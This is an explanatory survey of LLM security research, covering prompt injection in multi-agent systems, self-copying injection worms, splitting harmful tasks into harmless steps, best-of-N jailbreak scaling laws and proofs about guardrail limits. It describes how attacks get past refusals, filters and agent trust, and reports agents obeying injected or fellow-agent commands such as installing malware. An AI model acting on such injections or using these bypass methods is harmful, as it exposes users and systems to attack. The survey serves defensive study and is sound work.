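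Agents sometimes trust tool outputs more than text from other agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 50 injections on each of 14 routes, using three models from 2024. For the most vulnerable model on each route, injections succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs, 31% through messages between agents and 19% through the user's input.

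Cryptographically signing each message and recording where its content came from cut the 31% rate to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can sign its own messages, so the record of origins may matter more than the signature. Paul and Nandy report that four defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for the separate categories average about 3.2%. They used a fixed set of injections, and an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

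### Requests from a fellow agent

Some models refuse a command from a user but run the same command when another agent sends it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) built small test applications around 17 models and tried to get each model to install malware. The command arrived directly in a prompt, in a document that the agent looked up, or in a request from another agent that had read such a document.

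The first version of the paper reported that 82.4% of models (14 of 17) ran the malware when another agent asked them to. A later version covers a slightly different set of 18 models, with six prompts on each route, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. The last column below instead counts every attempt in the later version's detailed results.

| Route | First version, models | Later version, models | Later version, attempts |
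|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Fellow agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

In the first version, twice as many models obeyed a fellow agent as obeyed a direct prompt. In the later version, the gap is only seven percentage points when counted by attempts. A few models still fit the original claim well. Llama 4, for example, resisted all 12 prompts that came directly or in a document, but ran the malware in four of six attempts when another agent asked.

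The difference may not be due to the command coming from another agent. The direct prompts and the documents surrounded the command with urgent, suspicious-looking demands, while in the example that Lupinacci and colleagues show, the second agent received only the command. A fairer comparison would have had a user send the command alone too.

Restricting the second agent's tools stopped the attack in one case. When its only tool tested network connections, the attack failed on all three models tried, because the agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest. When the agent had a more flexible tool that could also run other commands, the attack succeeded on all three.

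Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, looked more directly at identity, using newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of models and existing agent software. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky aim, such as following an injected instruction, while the other three served the user. The researchers also varied the labels that told the orchestrator which model each subagent was.

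Swapping the labels that showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems, though Mao and colleagues counted only 760 such cases among 27,826 valid runs. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the software passed it enough evidence to check.

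### Instructions that copy themselves

An injection can spread if it tells an agent to pass the injection on. Greshake and colleagues described this possibility in 2023, and several groups demonstrated it in 2024. *Agent Smith* (2024) used a single image to spread a jailbreak among up to a million simulated agents. Morris II spread a prompt between AI email assistants, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with showing that such attacks were feasible. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari made prompts copy themselves between the agents of one system, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Their defence, LLM Tagging, greatly reduced the spread when they combined it with other safeguards.

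In a simple model of an injection spreading from one agent, each infected agent contacts k others once and infects each with probability q. It therefore infects kq agents on average, and the nth round of contacts produces an average of (kq)ⁿ new infections. With k = 5 and q = 0.3, kq is 1.5, and the tenth round averages about 58 new infections. If a defence lowers q to 0.1, kq falls to 0.5 and the tenth round averages about 0.001. The injection tends to spread when kq is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1, so a defence can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. Even with k = 5 and q = 0.3, about 32% of outbreaks die out by chance.

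Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured something close to q on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran the unmodified program on an isolated network. The injection got an agent to copy it into a settings file that OpenClaw loads into the system prompt at every session, so a stranger's message gained the highest level of trust and survived restarts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems like this, while traditional security models assume the reverse.

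A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the injection, carried out its harmful command after a restart, and later passed the injection on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax M2.5. An infected agent could try each target up to three times. On the first attempt alone, the rate was 22% on Kimi K2.5 and 62% on MiniMax M2.5.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that each infected agent would infect between 2.0 and 4.2 others, assuming five contacts per round. They project that even if owners cleaned up half of all infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% of agents would be infected in the long run. Both estimates depend on the number of contacts, which the researchers chose and did not measure.

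The formula kq also doesn't account for the shrinking number of uninfected agents as an injection spreads, or for repeated contact between agents in the same group. It uses a single value of q, but real agents run different models, so q varies, and it can also fall along a chain. When agents passed the injection on in their own words, it became vaguer, and chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when agents recommended a malicious add-on, which stayed the same at every step. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread on real messaging channels, where people may notice odd requests and other messages take up some of an agent's attention.

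They tested defences on four of the five models, where the success rate without any defence was 65%. The strictest written rules, which told agents never to change their own settings at someone else's request, lowered it to 37%. With five contacts, that still gives a kq of 1.85. OpenClaw's built-in controls had very different effects:

| Control | Injection saved | Harmful command ran | Injection passed on |
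|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricting which commands can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents with restricted commands did no harm themselves but could still infect an agent without the restriction. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a sealed-off environment and discards any change to the settings file when the session ends. It presumably also discards changes the owner wanted, which may be one reason people leave it off. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could analyse had the sandbox switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

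### Harmful tasks in harmless steps

An attacker can also divide a forbidden task so that no agent sees the whole of it. Suppose a customer wants to know who the murderer is in the detective novel. The customer opens five separate chats with the bookshop's assistant and asks in each whether a different suspect appears in the sequel. Four do, so the customer can guess that the fifth is the murderer. Each question is ordinary, and no single chat reveals what the customer is doing.

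*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this with 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records, in a simulated company. A language model divided each task into an average of six steps. The researchers cleared the conversation between steps, as if the attacker had used a new account each time, but kept the changes each step had made to the company's files and databases.

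When given each task whole, six of the seven agents tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks. When given the tasks in steps, these six refused at least one step in 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out the steps, not refusals.

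If an agent refuses each of n steps independently with probability r, it refuses at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For six steps, the observed rates imply that r was only about 1% to 3%. Three separate safety classifiers also judged about 97% of the steps harmless, so most steps evidently contained little for any safeguard to detect.

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse. It never refused, but it completed none of the tasks. This suggests that attackers need a capable model for such tasks, and that dividing the work lets them use one that would refuse the whole task. The researchers did not report testing the small model on the separate steps, which might have been easier for it.

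One possible defence is to keep each user's recent requests and check them together. An attacker can get around this by using several accounts or by giving different steps to different companies' models. In a real espionage campaign reported in November 2025, attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Dividing a task can also work within one conversation with one agent. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, with four models from Anthropic and Google. They made 204 harmful requests to each model, 816 in all. Eight succeeded when the researchers asked in chat, and the count was the same when they put the requests in a data file or in a single code-editing task. They then had the agent build and improve a piece of software over a longer session. After about six exchanges,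 the agent began writing harmful answers into the software's files as data. It did so for all 816 requests, and two expert evaluators judged every answer specific and usable.

The 816 successes were not independent. The researchers usually added requests in small batches within a session, so the agent's earlier harmful answers were already part of its work when it reached later requests. The effect may therefore resemble gradual escalation in chat. The researchers tested only one product, between April and June 2026.

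Kumar and Maple suggest that safeguards should inspect the files an agent writes and monitor the whole session, since checking each chat message can miss both. They did not test these measures, and they note that it is still hard to block such sessions without also blocking legitimate security research.

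## How much of the problem comes from randomness in generation?

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again and may get a different reply, because models usually sample each reply from a distribution of possible ones. This is one reason people call the weaknesses of language models probabilistic. But an attacker can also change the prompt between attempts, which would help even against a model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

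### Repeated attempts

Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a prompt's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 0.1%, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal. But 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, or about 690 here. If the developer cuts p to 0.01%, the attacker needs ten times as many.

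The attempts don't have to come from one person. If an injection in a web page hijacks 0.1% of the agents that read it, and 1,000 agents read the page, the chance that it hijacks at least one is again 63%.

The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. If a provider closes an account after 50 suspicious requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5% per account.

### Why hard prompts matter

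In practice, repeated attempts often succeed less than the formula predicts. In tests of a self-copying injection on OpenClaw agents, the first attempt on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 22% of the time, so at least one of three independent attempts should have succeeded about 53% of the time. The actual figure was 40%, probably because some trials were harder than others, so those that had failed once were more likely than average to fail again.

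Suppose every prompt in a test set succeeds 5% of the time. After 100 attempts at each, 99.4% of the prompts will have succeeded at least once. Now suppose the success rates range evenly from 0 to 10%. The mean is still 5%, but only about 90% of the prompts will have succeeded. A prompt with a rate of 0.5%, for example, still has a 61% chance of failing all 100 times. The share of prompts that survive n attempts is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the range:

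(1/0.1) ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp, from 0 to 0.1, = 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1),

which is close to 10/n when n is large. The table adds a third case, in which the rates range evenly from 1% to 9%, again with a mean of 5%.

| Attempts at each prompt | Survivors, all rates 5% | Survivors, rates 0–10% | Survivors, rates 1–9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
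| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 1.0% | 0.00005% |

When all prompts have the same success rate, each further attempt removes the same fraction of those that have not yet succeeded, so their share falls exponentially. When success rates range down to zero, the remaining prompts are increasingly ones that almost never succeed. Their share then follows a power law, with ten times as many attempts leaving about a tenth as many prompts. But if no success rate is below 1%, the share eventually falls exponentially.

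Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For large n, the share of prompts still unbroken after n attempts falls as n^(−b) if the density of prompts with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When b is small, many prompts are nearly unbreakable and the attacker makes slow progress. In data from jailbreaks of several companies' models, each prompt followed an exponential curve, and the average across prompts usually followed a power law. The same happened when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so the pattern is not specific to refusal.

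### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The jailbreak data came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024). Their attack makes small random changes to a request, such as altered capitalization, and repeats this until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They used 159 harmful requests, allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked apparent successes by hand. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once without these changes worked 0.6% of the time. Most successes needed far fewer than 10,000 attempts, and the rate on Claude had reached 41% after 100.

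The success rates roughly fitted the curve

−log ASR = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts, a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly further attempts help. When the ASR is close to 1, −log ASR is almost equal to the share of requests that have survived. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

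Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per prompt to predict attack success rates at 1,000. They estimated how success rates vary across the whole set of prompts, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the more obvious method of estimating each prompt's rate separately and putting it into the formula for repeated attempts. With that method, a prompt that fails all 100 times gets an estimated rate of zero, so its forecast stays at zero however many attempts are made. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first attempt can overtake another as attempts accumulate, so rates based on different numbers of attempts are hard to compare.

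### Polynomial and exponential regimes

An attacker can combine repeated sampling with a better prompt. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding an optimized string to each request can change the shape of the curve as well as its level. They call the string a prompt injection, although it serves as a jailbreak. If Π_k is the probability that at least one of k replies is unsafe, then for large k

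1 − Π_k ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk).

The parameter μ depends on the safest prompts in the set. If the model's replies to some prompts are almost certain to be safe, μ is zero, the exponential factor equals 1, and only the power law remains, which is the polynomial regime. If even the safest prompts get an unsafe reply 1% of the time, μ is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The parameter ν describes how rare prompts near this safest level are. A smaller ν means they are more common, which slows the attacker. C sets the overall level. In the made-up example, ν is 1 for both ranges of success rates, while μ is 0 for the range from 0 to 10% and 0.01 for the range from 1% to 9%.

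Without an added string, attacks followed the power law. With one, the share of failures fell much faster on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, but GPT-4.5 stayed close to the power law. The string apparently gave the attacker a reasonable chance on every request to the small model, but still almost no chance on some requests to GPT-4.5. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes similar behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, under two automated attack methods and on two sets of harmful requests. Promptfoo's *Prompt Length Exponential Jailbreak* lists ten tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4, three Llama models and two OLMo models.

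Halder and colleagues also derived both regimes from a spin glass, a model that physicists use for disordered magnets. In this model, the possible replies form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe ones. A short string acts like a weak field and produces the polynomial regime, while a long string acts like a strong field and produces the exponential one. This shows that a simple system can have both regimes, but it is not direct evidence that language models work the same way.

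### The trap model

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential regime. His barrier model is a trap model, a type that physicists use for particles escaping from wells of different depths. It splits each barrier in two, so that an attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here α depends on the request, η also depends on the exact version of the prompt, and T is the temperature. If α is 2 and η is 1, an attempt succeeds 5.0% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% of the time at 0.5. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that controls the size of η, and the correlation between α and that parameter.

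In this model, the barriers for different requests roughly follow a bell curve, which has too few extremely hard requests to produce a power law. The exponent therefore rises with the number of attempts. In a test with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests, it rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. With an exponent of 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of surviving requests to a tenth, and with an exponent of 2, to a hundredth. A power law fitted to a small number of attempts can therefore make an AI model look safer than it is. Biroli's model, fitted on up to 100 attempts, predicted results for up to 10,000 attempts more accurately than Feng and colleagues' method.

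Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once all but the hardest request have almost certainly succeeded, the average depends on that one, and a single request always follows an exponential curve. As this explanation predicts, the exponential regime started later when he included more requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had seen a related exception in Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the allowed attempts.

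The same effect could explain Halder and colleagues' results, since a strong attack breaks the hardest request in a set sooner. However, Biroli used random changes to prompts, and he does not expect his model to describe the optimized strings that Halder and colleagues used. Repeating their experiments with more requests would help settle the question. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, in which success rises with the attacker's computing effort and then levels off.

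Biroli's absolute success rates are much less reliable than the shape of his curves. In a blind check of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, people considered only 14% of the replies flagged by his main judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. His model's predictions held up under both judges. Most of the tests added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the language model, which a chatbot user cannot do. A smaller test that altered characters instead gave similar results.

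### How much a refusal can hide

Lin, Suri and colleagues, in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, criticize current safety evaluations for judging individual samples when a prompt has many possible replies. The hidden probabilities of harm that Kapoor and colleagues found in four small open models are estimates of a quantity they call *harmful reachability*. For a prompt x, it is

H_L(x) = ∑ p(y | x), summed over every reply y of L tokens that a judge rates harmful.

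The full sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ replies of just eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues therefore limited their search to eight tokens and followed at most the two most probable tokens at each step, which leaves no more than 256 replies. They did this for plain requests and for the same requests inside 18 known jailbreak templates.

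| Model | Greedy ASR, plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

Reachability on plain requests differs across models by a factor of about 100, a difference that does not appear in the greedy ASR. If each attempt had a 0.211 probability of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within three attempts. At 0.002, that would take about 350 attempts. Mistral had by far the highest reachability on plain requests, but the Qwen models did worse under the templates, so reachability and resistance to rewording are evidently different properties.

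Eight tokens cover only the start of an answer, so the figures mostly reflect how likely a model is to begin complying. The search ignores every token outside the top two, so it can miss rare harmful replies, which matter most to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. It also requires access to token probabilities, and the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters. Reachability does have some value in predicting how often a model gives harmful replies. Kapoor and colleagues took 540 combinations of request and template for each model and sampled 100 replies to each. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful replies was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model.

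### Attacks without sampling

Sampling can make jailbreaks much more effective, but it is not their main cause, because many published attacks work even when the model always chooses the most probable token. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers usually judge attacks on a single reply generated this way, known as greedy decoding. Drawing repeated samples as well raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

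Hughes and colleagues tested the effects of changing the prompt and resampling the reply separately. When they set the temperature to 0, the ASR for text fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). They also repeated each plain request 500 times at a temperature of 1, so that only the sampling varied. On three leading models, random changes to the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did, so changing the prompt mattered more than resampling the reply. Commercial services are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0, partly because of rounding differences, but repeating plain requests at that setting did little to raise the ASR.

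With fully deterministic decoding, a particular wording either always works or never does. An attacker who doesn't know which wordings work can try random ones. If a share q of random rewordings work, the probability that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The formula is the same as for repeated sampling, but the randomness comes from the attacker's choice of wording, so the developer cannot switch it off.

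Image classifiers have a similar weakness, although a standard classifier always gives the same picture the same label. Attackers can make a classifier choose the wrong label with *adversarial examples*, such as pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. A simple classifier might multiply each of a picture's 150,000 colour values by either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and choose a label based on whether the total is above zero. If an attacker changes every value by 0.004, about one step on the usual brightness scale, and always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.015. The classifier could therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against someone who chooses the changes.

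Text attacks work somewhat differently because an attacker has to replace whole tokens. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and refusal training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Most would be gibberish, but optimized suffixes can be gibberish and still work. The model has to learn from limited examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Where it learns this wrongly, an attack can work even without random sampling.

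*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* examined language models trained to detect spam, which assign a label instead of writing a reply. At every model size studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computing effort. The paper suggests that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run if larger models and further training against attacks keep shifting the trend in their favor.

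Greedy decoding blocks a harmful reply that appears once in 1,000 samples, but it can also make some jailbreaks more reliable. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 60% of the time, greedy decoding may produce one every time. When Hughes and colleagues reused successful prompts at a temperature of 1, the prompts worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, they tended to work either almost every time or almost never.

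## Is complete protection mathematically impossible?

Attacks can work even on a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so removing randomness would not make a model safe. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to prove the more general claim that no defence of a certain kind can stop every attack. Each proof holds only under certain conditions, which headlines usually omit.

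### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. If α is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt, then

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is the bad source and P₊ the good one. A prompt changes the shares, just as a fictional framing makes a model more likely to continue a story than to answer as an assistant.

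Suppose the bookshop's assistant is a mixture of a discreet bookseller (99.99%) and a gossip who reveals endings (0.01%). An attacker writes a prompt in the gossip's style. Each sentence is ten times as likely to come from the gossip as from the bookseller, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of the gossip by ten.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of gossip to bookseller | Gossip's share |
|---|---|---|
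| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 2 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | about 100 to 1 | 99% |

If further training cuts the gossip's initial share to one in 100 million, the attacker needs eight sentences instead of four for even odds. An attacker who only repeats a plain question, hoping the gossip will answer, would need about 69 million attempts instead of 6,900 for the same odds. Making a behaviour rarer is therefore a much better defence against repetition than against a well-chosen prompt.

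The theorem generalizes this. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and γ is a negative score that the bad source's average never exceeds. They prove that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, however small ε is. Here β is a lower bound on how strongly an average sentence from the bad source points to that source. In the example, β is log 10, or about 2.3.

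Common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the system prompt sets a good example, the attack length that the theorem guarantees is sufficient grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. Choosing the best-behaved of n replies adds (log n)/β sentences to the attack. In a conversation, the model's own good replies shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

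For models in Meta's Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, those values imply a prompt of one to seven sentences. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, and a default system prompt delayed the change by about one more. But nobody can extract a model's true bad source, so the researchers substituted a copy of the model they had trained to misbehave. They also tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, not dangerous instructions.

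According to the abstract, the result covers any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but the theorem's conditions are stricter. The bad source has to stay bad whatever text precedes it, so the theorem would not apply if some prompts made that source behave well. Its writing also has to remain distinguishable from the good source's. A small chance of one bad reply does not guarantee either condition.

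The result implies that a deployed model that very rarely misbehaves on ordinary prompts may still have little protection against unusual ones. It doesn't show that an attacker can obtain any particular dangerous answer. It also applies only to the model itself, so a separate classifier might still recognize a prompt written in the bad source's style.

### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study such classifiers, which they call filters. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Writing the harmful prompts takes about as long as writing innocent ones. The filter has to accept innocent prompts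 with high probability, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.

The proof depends on *time-lock puzzles*. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once doesn't speed it up. Suppose a puzzle takes 1,000 steps to open, the model can use 2,000 steps on a prompt, and the filter can use 100. The model can read the message, but the filter can't detect that there is one. A filter that could also use 2,000 steps could open the puzzle, but it would need about as much computation as the model, and the developer would then have to ensure that the filter was safe.

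Ball and colleagues also prove versions for more powerful filters, limited only to polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of computation). In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). In another, the model has a public key that anyone can use, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is possible. Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions. The weak point of both proofs is that they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

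Filtering a model's replies can also fail, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem showing this applies when the harm depends on something hidden in the reply that no efficient filter can detect, not when the reply gives forbidden instructions in plain words. Ball and colleagues accept that filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize.

The researchers built special models for all these theorems, and they concede that the one in the main theorem may behave in contrived ways. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that took more than $60 million.

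A simpler version of the problem has already appeared in practice. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze got forbidden requests past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by using a substitution cipher that the models could decode but the filters could not. However, a developer can train a filter on known ciphers, so this doesn't show that filters will always miss requests the models can decode.

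If some models are impossible to protect with a weaker filter, no method of building such filters can be guaranteed to work for every model, though a particular model might still be easy to protect. Quanta Magazine goes further than the theorem when it concludes that the results should hold for every system that relies on filters, including future ones. The main theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and design while in use, so it doesn't rule out detectors that read the model's activations. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgment can't be separate from intelligence arguably supports using such detectors.

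### Gödel's theorem and finite guardrails

A proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev led to some of the broadest claims that complete protection is impossible. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported the proof in June, and NIST concluded in its press release that no AI system's rules can hold against every possible prompt.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) extends this result to guardrails, by which he means every kind of control around a model. He represents guardrails as a checker that accepts a true statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then shows that no checker can verify proofs for all true statements.

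The proof in Vassilev's manuscript follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Consider this statement about a prompt x:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of all but finitely many prompts. A program could search through every possible proof until it found one that establishes the statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. The program would have to contain the number n, but that takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, it takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that had been proved to need more than a million. So the search can't succeed, and the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

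Vassilev's proof shows a limit on what the checker can prove about the length of programs. It does not show that the checker lets a harmful prompt through, so it is not enough to establish his conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy." A guardrail can block a request for a weapon without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print the request. Vassilev also takes the prompts in his proof from the set that the policy already blocks.

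A policy with the single rule "block every prompt" is also a counterexample, because it is finite and no prompt gets past it. Vassilev doesn't require a policy to let useful prompts through, a condition that would exclude this case. His version of the theorem for models with finite context windows promises a true statement that the checker fails to verify, but in one of its two cases the statement is false.

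The headlines did not distort the paper, since Vassilev makes the same broad claim himself. Published responses to the proof are hard to find, but it establishes much less than he concludes. Every useful set of guardrails may well have gaps, but the evidence for that comes from tests rather than from this proof.

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. He recommends that organizations keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

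### Two theorems about prompt injection

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that it cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

We can illustrate the proof by treating prompts as points on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its level of danger and anything below 0.5 is safe. The program has to leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the safety limit.

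A program that turned every prompt into 0.2 would be continuous and safe, but useless. One that turned only the unsafe prompts into 0.2 would be safe and useful, but not continuous, because its output would jump at 0.5. Ordinary filters that block some prompts and pass others make the same kind of jump. Bhatt and colleagues list these filters among the defences that the theorem does not rule out, along with refusal training, checks on the model's replies and human review.

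The computer program Lean checked the proofs, so the mathematics is sound, but they guarantee only a mild failure, at prompts exactly on the limit. Clearly unsafe prompts are certain to get through only if danger rises steeply enough near the limit compared with how much rewriting the prompts can reduce it.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) want a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse or use a tool, to depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on how an attacker has encoded it. They argue that nothing inside the model can guarantee this if the model processes trusted and untrusted text together.

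Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart from the numbers inside the model. If both kinds are equally common, even the best method makes errors at a rate of

½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.9, the error rate is 5%. For single words considered alone, some overlap is certain, because a word like "the" appears in both kinds of text. But the model's later activations also reflect the context, including role tags, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Whether better training or design could remove that overlap is the very thing a developer would want to know.

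They also argue that a finite amount of training can't certify that a model will treat infinitely many encodings alike. That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. But an uncertified model doesn't necessarily fail, and a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one.

Pant and colleagues exclude designs that enforce the separation by other means, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or systems in which an outside program decides which tools the model may use. CaMeL's interpreter is one such program.

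### How much usefulness a theorem demands

Nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses everything, so a theorem that perfect safety is impossible has to specify how useful the system must be. Otherwise, the refusing model is a counterexample. Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts, and Bhatt and colleagues require safe prompts to pass unchanged. Chen and colleagues' theorem about refusal-escape directions similarly concerns a conflict with the model's ordinary answers. By contrast, a model that refuses everything would satisfy Pant and colleagues' property exactly, because its decisions never change, so their conclusion can't hold for every model unless they exclude that one.

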